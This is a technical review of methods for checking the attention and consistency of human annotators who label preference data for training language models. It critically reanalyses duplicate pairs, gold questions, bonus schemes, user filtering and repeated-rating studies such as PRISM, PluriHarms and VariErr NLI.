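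δ is also likely to be highest on the pairs where an expert is least useful. Suppose every attentive annotator wavers over a pair and chooses A 60% of the time. They will repeat their first answer 52% of the time (0.6² + 0.4²), exactly as often as they agree with an expert who wavers in the same way. Now suppose instead that 60% firmly prefer A and 40% firmly prefer B. Attentive annotators then repeat their answer every time, but still agree with an expert drawn at random from the same population only 52% of the time. Duplicates therefore have a large advantage when tastes differ, and none when everyone finds the choice close.

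The formula also assumes that an annotator who attends to a pair the first time attends to it the second time. If they lapse independently on each occasion, η² replaces η, and 90% agreement with no wavering means η = 0.89 instead of 0.8.

The other assumption, that careless annotators choose at random, is riskier when pay depends on agreement. Someone who always picks the longer answer will pass every duplicate without reading either answer. Swapping the two answers on the second showing exposes people who always click on the left, but not people who choose by length.

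Adding easy pairs with known answers would resolve the ambiguity about the 90%. The annotator with η = 0.8 would get about 10% of them wrong, and the one with η = 1 almost none.

### Identical answers and reversed repeats

Qiu and colleagues used both catch items and repeated pairs in their study of how similar AI models' answers are. Their eight annotators rated similarity rather than preference. They rated the overall similarity of two answers from 1 to 5 in the first round, then rated similarity in meaning and form separately in the second. The main set had 90 pairs, each rated by three annotators. The added catch items showed two copies of the same answer, for which the correct rating is 5, and the repeats showed some ordinary pairs in reverse order.

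As reported earlier, the annotators gave identical pairs a 5 in all but two of 48 judgments, but changed 26% of their ratings on the reversed pairs. Even if both exceptions were random clicks, and allowing for the one in five random clicks that would land on 5, annotators would have clicked at random in only about 5% of judgments. That would change only about 8% of repeated ratings. Random clicks would also have moved some ratings by two points or more, and none moved that far. Most of the changes therefore came from attentive people wavering between neighbouring ratings, so averaging three annotators' ratings, as the researchers did, was a better response than excluding anyone.

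One limit of the catch items is that identical answers, like scrambled text, can be recognised at a glance. The items also test only the top of the scale, so someone who clicked 5 on everything would pass both the identical pairs and the repeats. Including a few pairs with nothing in common would catch that person.

### Choosing gold questions by a reward model's certainty

Scrambled or identical answers are easy to make but don't look like ordinary work. Liu, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions*, propose instead taking gold questions from the ordinary pairs, using two criteria. The answer should be highly certain, because otherwise a company can't tell a careless annotator from one with a different opinion. The question should also have the same format as the rest, so that annotators can't save their effort for the checks.

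They find such pairs with a reward model, whose scores for the two answers give a probability, P, that people prefer A. The certainty of the pair is

certainty = 2 × |P − 0.5|

A pair with P = 0.5 has a certainty of 0, and one with P = 0.99 has a certainty of 0.98. The company ranks all its pairs by certainty and uses the top few dozen, or up to about 100, as gold questions. Liu and colleagues suggest that human experts could then remove any unsuitable questions.

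To test the ranking, the researchers compared a reward model's choices with the existing labels in six datasets. In most, the two matched on more than 90% of the most certain tenth of pairs and matched less often on less certain pairs. Two other reward models showed a similar pattern. However, not all of the labels recorded human choices. In one dataset, GPT-4 had scored the answers, and in another the researchers kept only pairs with one safe and one unsafe answer.

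A match of just over 90% is also low for an answer key. If a gold set matched the existing labels 92% of the time, an annotator who reproduced those labels exactly would fail 8% of the gold questions. Doubling that figure to estimate their lapse rate would give 16%.

The two criteria also conflict. The pairs with the most certain answers may have the same layout as the rest, but they are unusually easy, so they can measure how often an annotator clicks at random but not how often the annotator misjudges a difficult pair.

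### An experiment with 90 annotators

Liu and colleagues compared these gold questions with instructed questions in an experiment on the recruitment platform Prolific. Each of the 90 annotators judged which answer was safer in each of nine pairs from PKU-SafeRLHF, two of which were checks. For 45 annotators, the checks were the pairs with the highest certainty, with preference probabilities above 0.9999. The other 45 saw the same two pairs with an added sentence telling them which answer to select. Everyone knew that there was a check and that passing it would earn a bonus worth half the base pay.

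The researchers then measured how often annotators' choices on the other seven pairs matched the dataset's labels:

| Type of check | Passed both checks | Failed at least one | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gold questions chosen by certainty | 92.2% | 81.1% | 11.1 points |
| Instructed questions | 90.3% | 83.3% | 7.0 points |

Liu and colleagues have thin evidence for their conclusion that the gold questions were better at identifying good annotators. The two differences are 4.1 points apart, which is less than a third of one answer out of seven. If each answer were an independent draw, the margin of error on that comparison would be about 10 points, even with the most favourable split between those who passed and those who failed.

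Two checks are also weak evidence about any one annotator. Someone who clicks at random will pass both 25% of the time, and someone with a lapse rate of 20% will pass both 81% of the time.

Even with more people, a larger difference would not prove that the gold questions measure attention better. They require the same judgment as the ordinary pairs, so an annotator with an unusual idea of what is safe may read everything and still fail a gold question and disagree with more of the other labels. Passing an instructed question doesn't depend on that idea in the same way, but here the added sentence could contradict the main task. In one check, annotators had to select an answer with tips for making a former partner feel bad, although their instructions were to choose the safer answer.

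The accuracy measure is more defensible for safety than for matters of taste. The researchers kept only ordinary pairs for which a reward model gave the labelled answer a probability above 90%, so most had a fairly clear answer. But in one pair about ways to avoid paying for copyrighted material, one answer said there were no legal ways, and the other suggested works in the public domain and guidelines for educational use. A careful annotator could reasonably find the second answer harmless and more accurate. For pairs such as the long and short advice about necklaces, a match with the existing label would mostly show that the annotator shares the earlier annotator's taste.

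### Gold answers that record a majority's taste

A reward model can be certain about a pair on which people disagree, so high certainty is weak evidence that everyone would choose the same answer. *Diverging Preferences* found that standard reward models scored two answers about as far apart when annotators disagreed as when they agreed. A model that predicted choices perfectly would give the long answer a probability of 80% if 80% of people preferred it, and the company would not select that pair.

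Suppose that in five of 20 gold questions, the reward model scores a long answer far above a short one. An annotator who reads everything and sincerely prefers short answers will fail all five and score 75%. A company that estimates lapses by doubling the error rate will conclude that they lapse half the time.

If the company excludes such people, its data will contain fewer of their preferences. If it pays a bonus for passing, they have a reason to choose the answer they think the reward model would score higher. Either way, a reward model trained on the new labels will probably favour long answers more strongly, and the company may then pick even more gold questions of this kind.

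Experts who review gold questions may share the majority's taste, and so may miss questions that penalize a genuine minority preference. A company could show each candidate question twice to a varied group of annotators who have passed checks that don't depend on taste, such as scrambled answers, and drop any question on which someone chose the "wrong" answer both times. With 15 annotators, the panel would lack a group that makes up 20% of the population only 3.5% of the time, though it would still miss small minorities. This takes 30 labels per question, but the company can reuse the question with many annotators.

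### Why annotators aim for the pass mark

Both papers by Liu and colleagues also model how pay affects effort. Many companies pay a bonus to annotators who reach a pass mark. More control items measure each annotator more precisely, but that precision also helps annotators judge how little effort they need to pass.

For example, suppose the pass mark is 80% and reading less carefully lowers an annotator's accuracy on the gold questions from 95% to 87%. With 20 gold questions, this reduces their chance of a bonus from 99.7% to 89%. With 100, it reduces it only from nearly 100% to about 98%, so the annotator risks much less by reading carelessly.

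In the model, annotators weigh a little more effort against a better chance of a bonus. More effort improves that chance substantially only near the pass mark, within a range that narrows as the number of control items grows. Annotators therefore settle just above the mark. A company can respond by raising the mark, but then some annotators will miss the bonus through bad luck. With n control items, the chance of missing it this way falls only in proportion to 1/√(n log n), whereas it would fall exponentially if annotators' effort were fixed.

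One simulation in *How Humans Help LLMs* tested bonus schemes using 100 duplicate pairs. The best of those tested had a pass mark of 85% agreement. The simulated annotators responded with an attention level of η = 0.82, for an expected agreement of about 90%. If the company could have observed attention directly, it would have paid for η = 0.94.

Liu and colleagues find that paying annotators in proportion to their score works better in theory than paying them for reaching a pass mark, because every extra correct answer raises their pay. They measure how much the company loses by not being able to observe annotators' attention perfectly. When the number of control items rises from 100 to 10,000, this loss falls about 100-fold with proportional pay and about 14-fold with a pass mark. However, the paper on golden questions notes that a pass mark gives the company clearer control over the quality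 that annotators choose.

These results assume that annotators dislike financial risk and know how their effort affects their score. Neither paper tests whether this is true of real annotators. The Prolific experiment offered everyone the same kind of bonus, so it can't show whether the bonus had an effect.

### Monitoring ordinary users

Some companies collect preferences from users as well as from paid annotators. ChatGPT, for instance, occasionally shows two answers to a user's question and asks which is better. Users know what they wanted to find out, but they have little reason to choose carefully. Gold questions don't suit this setting because users write their own questions, and duplicate pairs don't suit it because the company can't require anyone to judge a pair again.

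Cai and Li (2025), in *Users as Annotators*, suggest taking one answer from a stronger AI model and the other from a weaker one. An attentive user should choose the stronger model's answer more often, while someone who clicks at random will choose each model equally often. If μ is the share of comparisons that the stronger model would win among fully attentive people, the share it wins with a particular user is

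0.5 + η(μ − 0.5)

At μ = 0.7, a user with η = 1 chooses the stronger model 70% of the time, and a user with η = 0.5 chooses it 60% of the time. The method alternates between estimating each user's attention and estimating how attention varies across users, similar to how the Dawid–Skene method alternates between workers and answers. The company then trains only on labels from users who seem attentive. Cai and Li report that this filtering improved the trained model.

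The method needs many comparisons from each user. Distinguishing full attention from random clicking, with a 5% chance of each type of error, takes about 60 comparisons at μ = 0.7 and about 265 at μ = 0.6.

It also has the same kind of ambiguity as duplicate pairs. As Cai and Li point out, a user who chooses the stronger model 60% of the time could have η = 1 with μ = 0.6, or η = 0.2 with μ = 1. In their main analysis, they avoid this by assuming that μ is known and the same for everyone. They suggest estimating μ from a few dozen pairs labelled by engineers or language experts. But if the experts prefer the stronger model in 35 of 50 pairs, the margin of error on μ is about 13 percentage points. The 60% user's η could then be anywhere from about 0.3 to 1.

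Differences in taste are harder to fix with more labels. A user who likes the weaker model's shorter answers might choose the stronger model only 40% of the time. The formula doesn't allow a long-run share below 50% when μ is above 50%, so the method would treat this user as careless and probably discard their labels. Cai and Li suggest grouping users or taking their questions into account when μ varies. That would help if preferences depended on the topic, but not if two people asked the same question and wanted different kinds of answer.

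## Repeated ratings in language-model datasets

Public preference datasets rarely repeat items on purpose, so researchers have to look for accidental repeats to learn how stable the answers are. Ghafouri and colleagues did this in two datasets.

### Four types of answer

The idea of a non-attitude comes from the political scientist Philip Converse. In 1964 he reported that people's answers to some political questions had little connection with the answers the same people had given earlier. Ghafouri and colleagues distinguish four types of answer and recommend a different treatment for each:

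| Type | What lies behind the answer | What the developer should do |
|---|---|---|
| Non-attitude | No opinion; the person answers because the task requires it | Exclude it or give it less weight |
| Constructed preference | A judgment made on the spot, which depends on what stands out at that moment | Improve the question and interpret the answer cautiously |
| Measurement artefact | A problem with the task, such as a confusing scale or an answer nobody read | Fix the task or screen the annotators |
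| Genuine preference | A real opinion, though perhaps not a settled one | Train on it and preserve disagreement between people |

Collecting more answers won't turn non-attitudes into opinions, because the annotator has no opinion to report, and repeating a confusing question won't make it clearer. A constructed preference, however, does contain some information. Ghafouri and colleagues accept that someone who chooses A in 75% of contexts has a weak preference for A, and that training on it can be reasonable.

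### Identical answers in PRISM

The first dataset comes from *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues, 2024). Almost 1,400 people talked to 21 AI models and rated 68,371 answers with a slider that ran from "Terrible" to "Perfect". The software recorded the slider's position as a score from 1 to 100, without showing participants the number.

Ghafouri and colleagues found 683 pairs in which the same person had rated very similar content. In 136 of them (20%), the scores differed by at least 15 points. In 44 of those 136, the prompt, answer and model were identical. One person rated the same reply to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100.

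They classed 25 of the 44 cases (57%) as non-attitudes, including the greeting. Another 14 were constructed preferences. In one of these, a noncommittal answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model received scores of 87 and 54, and a reader could find the answer either balanced or evasive. Four were artefacts, including one in which the AI just repeated the prompt and received scores of 47 and 1. Only one case was classed as a genuine but unsettled preference.

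Ghafouri and colleagues acknowledge that the 57% doesn't measure how common non-attitudes are in PRISM, because it is a share of large inconsistencies. Kirk and colleagues had already examined a different set of 44 cases in which one person rated identical answers, without selecting for large gaps. The median gap was one point and the mean was 5.8, compared with a mean of 35.4 when different people rated the same exchange. Most of the variation in these ratings therefore came from differences between people.

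However, Kirk and colleagues' identical answers mostly came from related models responding to the same prompt, so people saw the copies together and could easily score them alike. The other 44 cases, which Ghafouri and colleagues describe as ratings on different occasions, may also have been copies shown together. After the opening turn of a PRISM conversation, participants saw two answers from the same model side by side, and sometimes these would have been identical. In one published example, a reply to someone's thanks for investment tips received scores of 100 and 50. That exchange seems unlikely to have come up twice in separate conversations.

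If the copies were side by side, the participant may have scored them differently to pick a winner, so the gap doesn't show that anyone changed their mind. *Prediction-Powered Smoothing and Validation for Disaggregated AI Evaluation* (2026) reports that PRISM participants gave an average of 81.7 to the answers they chose and 54.1 to the rest. Four of the nine examples that Ghafouri and colleagues print also include a score of exactly 50, which an untouched slider would record if it started in the middle.

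The types also depend more on the content than they appear to. All 18 inconsistencies on greetings and other generic exchanges were coded as non-attitudes, as were seven of the eight on factual questions, but none of the 18 on matters of opinion, values or specific tasks were. Ghafouri and colleagues take this pattern as a sign that the types are meaningful, but the coding had asked whether anyone could plausibly hold a preference about the content. A careless click on a greeting would therefore count as a non-attitude, and the same click on the Kanye answer as a constructed preference. The average score gaps for the two types are similar, at 36.5 and 33.1 points.

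The median PRISM participant reportedly gave conflicting scores on 56.4% of similar pairs, which is hard to reconcile with the analysis's overall figure of 20%. The higher figure probably reflects genuine preferences more than inconsistent rating. It is close to the 55% found in a robustness check of 43,933 pairs, and PRISM contains 42,306 pairs of different models' answers to the same opening prompt. If those pairs make up most of the check, it mainly counts cases where people preferred one model's answer to another's.

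### Similar prompts in PluriHarms

The second dataset comes from *PluriHarms* (Li, Mire and colleagues, 2026), in which 100 people rated the harmfulness of the same 150 requests to an AI on a scale from 0 to 100. It has no repeats. Ghafouri and colleagues used a measure of text similarity to find seven pairs of similar requests. One researcher judged that three pairs asked for the same thing in different words, and that in each of the other four, one request was worse than the other.

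On the three "equivalent" pairs, 16.7% of the paired ratings differed by more than 30 points:

| Subject of both requests | Average ratings | Gaps of more than 30 points |
|---|---|---|
| Education of Goldman Sachs executives | 6.2 and 6.2 | 5.0% |
| Finding weaknesses in software | 48.2 and 49.3 | 22.2% |
| Overriding a nuclear reactor's safety controls | 79.6 and 64.7 | 24.2% |

One person scored the two reactor requests 100 and 0. But the group as a whole also rated the second request 15 points lower, so the raters evidently didn't see the two as equivalent. Li and colleagues had an AI write 11 versions of each original request, from harmless to clearly harmful, and kept at most two of them. Two similar requests may therefore be versions that were meant to differ in harm. In the software pair, one request includes a statement that the weaknesses won't be exploited, while the other is for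 detailed steps.

A broader figure that 36% of ratings in PluriHarms were inconsistent is even weaker, because it includes every gap of at least 15 points on all seven pairs, including the four where the researcher expected a difference. Of the 240 gaps, 106 were on those four pairs and in the expected direction.

The Goldman Sachs pair works as an accidental control item because hardly anyone would find either question harmful. A random click on one of its two questions would produce a large gap at least as often as a random click on the other pairs. If people clicked at random equally often on every pair, carelessness would explain at most about five of the 22 to 24 percentage points on the other pairs. The rest would come from the wording or from people's uncertainty about how harmful the requests were.

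### Which raters look inconsistent

Ghafouri and colleagues also used PluriHarms when they found that filtering out inconsistent raters flipped 18.6% of harm verdicts. Their filter grouped requests by theme, such as child harm or privacy, rather than using repeated or similar requests. It calculated how much each person's ratings varied within a theme, then divided this variance by the variance expected in random sets of the same person's ratings. A low ratio counted as consistent.

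But requests on the same theme can differ greatly in severity. An annotator who rates a parent's safety question differently from a request for grooming advice will look less consistent than one who gives 90 to everything that mentions children.

People with low ratios also gave higher harm ratings (the correlation was −0.65), and the top of the scale could be one reason. Suppose two people rank ten requests in the same order, but the strict one always adds 40 points, up to the limit of 100:

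| | Five mild requests | Ratio | Five serious requests | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lenient rater | 0, 10, 20, 30, 40 | 0.27 | 50, 60, 70, 80, 90 | 0.27 |
| Strict rater | 40, 50, 60, 70, 80 | 0.48 | 90, 100, 100, 100, 100 | 0.04 |

The strict rater looks far more consistent on the serious theme only because their ratings can't go past the end of the scale. The same limit reduces the overall variance that the formula divides by, which makes this rater look less consistent on the mild theme. The two effects nearly cancel here, but if most themes were serious, the strict rater would look more consistent overall.

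Rating everything near the top therefore doesn't guarantee a low ratio, though the limit could still explain part of the correlation. A simple comparison of repeated scores has no such correction, so someone who gives 100 to everything would get a perfect score.

The filter's effect also appears to be smaller than reported. Removing the less consistent half of the raters changed the verdict, taken from five raters at a time, on 17 of the 150 requests (11.3%). Keeping only that half changed it on 11 (7.3%). The 18.6% appears to be the sum of the two. Similarly, the reported shift of 13.2 points in average ratings is the difference between the two halves, so removing one of them would move the overall average by about half as much.

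Keeping a random half of the raters would also have changed some verdicts, because Li and colleagues deliberately chose many borderline requests. Comparing the filtered verdicts with those from random halves would show how much of the 11.3% comes from the filter. Ghafouri and colleagues do not establish whether such filtering would improve a reward model.

### Inattention and richer noise models

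Ghafouri and colleagues argue that carelessness alone does not explain the inconsistent answers, because they persist among people who pass attention checks and answer clear items consistently, and because the inconsistencies depend on content and wording. Passing an attention check is weak evidence of careful reading elsewhere, and in PRISM the link with content comes partly from the coding. The contrast between the Goldman Sachs pair and the other two pairs supports their argument better.

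A second objection is that a richer noise model, perhaps with separate parameters for each annotator and item, could account for all of this. Ghafouri and colleagues accept that such models exist, but say these models treat the four types as different amounts of the same noise. They add that inconsistent raters tend to rate leniently, which a standard noise model doesn't predict.

The first point is more persuasive than the one about leniency. Even if a model estimates that an answer is unstable, the developer still has to decide whether to delete it, rewrite the question or keep it as a weak preference. The point about leniency relies on the variance ratio, and a model can easily include each person's tendency to be lenient or strict.

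### Preferences retested after three days

*Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, from October 2026, comes closer to a proper retest because the researchers didn't select the repeated comparisons for inconsistency. Participants compared two answers to questions from their own ChatGPT history, one answer that used personal information about them and one that didn't. In the three-day retest, with their earlier choices hidden, people favoured the same answer in 51 of 75 comparisons (68%), and strong preferences were more stable than slight ones.

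Moving from "slightly better" to "about the same" counted as a change, so chance agreement would be below 50%. In the main data, 18% of judgments were ties, and someone who answered at random in those proportions would favour the same side again about 41% of the time. The 68% is well above that, though with 75 comparisons its margin of error is at least 11 points.

These people had asked the questions themselves, so they had more reason to care about the answers than someone rating a greeting. Even so, about a third of their preferences changed within three days. Unlike copies on the same screen, these repeats gave people time to forget their first answer, but also to change their minds.

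Because of this instability, the researchers tested their reward model only on pairs with a "much better" answer, where it predicted 72.8% of choices. If people repeat a strong preference 73.9% of the time and each answer is an independent draw, a model that always predicted a person's usual choice would be right about 85% of the time. The reward model is therefore closer to the maximum possible accuracy than it seems, but its score doesn't measure how well it predicts slight preferences.

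### Asking annotators to check their reasons

*VariErr NLI* (2024) tests whether annotators stand by their reasons rather than whether they repeat their answers. Four annotators labelled 500 natural language inference items, deciding whether a second statement was true, false or impossible to determine given the first. They gave each item every label they thought valid and wrote a sentence explaining each one, which produced 1,933 explanations. At least a month later, each annotator judged whether every explanation, including their own, made sense for its label, without being told who had written it. They made 7,732 judgments in total.

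A label counts as an error if everyone who gave it rejects their own explanation for it. In one item, the first statement is that a newspaper insert might cost as little as 5 or 6 cents, and the second is that inserts can cost as much as $5. One annotator marked the second statement true, apparently after misreading cents as dollars, and later rejected their own explanation. Another marked it false because 5 cents is not $5, but also rejected that explanation later, presumably because a low minimum price doesn't rule out a high maximum. Two colleagues still found the second annotator's explanation acceptable. Both labels counted as errors, which left "impossible to determine" as the only valid one.

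Annotators still accepted 88.6% of their own explanations. Counting each label once per item, 129 of the 878 labels were errors. Removing them raised agreement between annotators from 0.35 to 0.50, on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. Keeping only explanations that most of the other annotators accepted raised agreement to 0.69, but part of that rise is automatic because the rule removes labels that the other annotators rejected.

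Items had an average of 1.76 different labels before the check and 1.50 after annotators removed their own errors. About two-thirds of the labels beyond the first on each item therefore remained, as legitimate differences in interpretation. The researchers had chosen items with known disagreement, so neither the error rate nor the amount of variation is typical.

They then tested whether automatic methods could find the errors. Each method ranked all 878 labels from most to least suspicious:

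| Method | Errors among the 100 most suspicious labels |
|---|---|
| Random order | 15 |
| How a small AI model learns each label during training (three versions) | 18 to 24 |
| Labels that few of 100 crowd workers chose | 35 |
| GPT-4's judgment of the explanations | 46 |
| The other three annotators' judgments of the explanations | 47 |

GPT-4 nearly matched the human judges, but it was given the explanations, while the training-based methods used only the labels. Those methods were more useful for breaking ties when labels were ranked by how few of the four annotators had chosen them. This combined ranking was slightly better overall than the one from human judgments.

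GPT-4 is now several generations old, so its score is a poor guide to current systems. *EVADE* (2025) tries to automate more of the process by having language models both write and check the explanations. This could save a lot of work, since each annotator in the original study spent about 26 hours on the first round and 15 on the second. However, if a model rejects its own explanation for a label, that is evidence that the label is hard to defend, but not that the person who chose it would take it back.

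### Repeating an answer and standing by it

Repeating an item can make a mistake look like a genuine preference, because an annotator who reads cents as dollars may do so again a month later. Asking annotators to explain their ratings can expose the mistake, especially when they also see other people's explanations. But those explanations may also persuade annotators to give up their own view, and hiding who wrote them only partly prevents this.

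Repeating a comparison reveals unstable preferences better than checking explanations does. An annotator who chose the short necklace answer because jewellery is a matter of taste may still find that explanation reasonable a month later, but prefer the long answer. A bad explanation usually means a bad label in language inference, but people often have good reasons for either choice when they state a preference. Writing explanations may also make annotators more careful, so the error rate in *VariErr NLI* may not apply to labels given with a quick click.

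A developer could use both methods on the same items, first repeating the question without showing the earlier answer, then showing the annotator both answers and asking about the first:

| Repeated answer | Annotator stands by the first answer | Annotator takes it back |
|---|---|---|
| Same | Settled preference | Misunderstanding that happened twice |
| Different | Close call, or a real change of mind | Probably a slip the first time |

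Ghafouri and colleagues recommend repeating 5% to 8% of each annotator's items, with at least 20 other items in between, and consider 15 to 20 repeats per person enough. That is optimistic for judging individuals, because someone who gives the same answer on 16 of 20 repeats could have a true rate anywhere from 56% to 94%. In their budget example, five annotators rate 2,000 items each. Repeating 5% of the items gives 100 repeats per person, which adds $250 to a $5,000 budget and would reduce the margin of error to about eight percentage points. Reviewing explanations adds far more work. The second round of *VariErr NLI* added more than half to the annotators' working time, so a developer might reserve such reviews for items on which the repeated answers conflict and a sample of those on which they agree.
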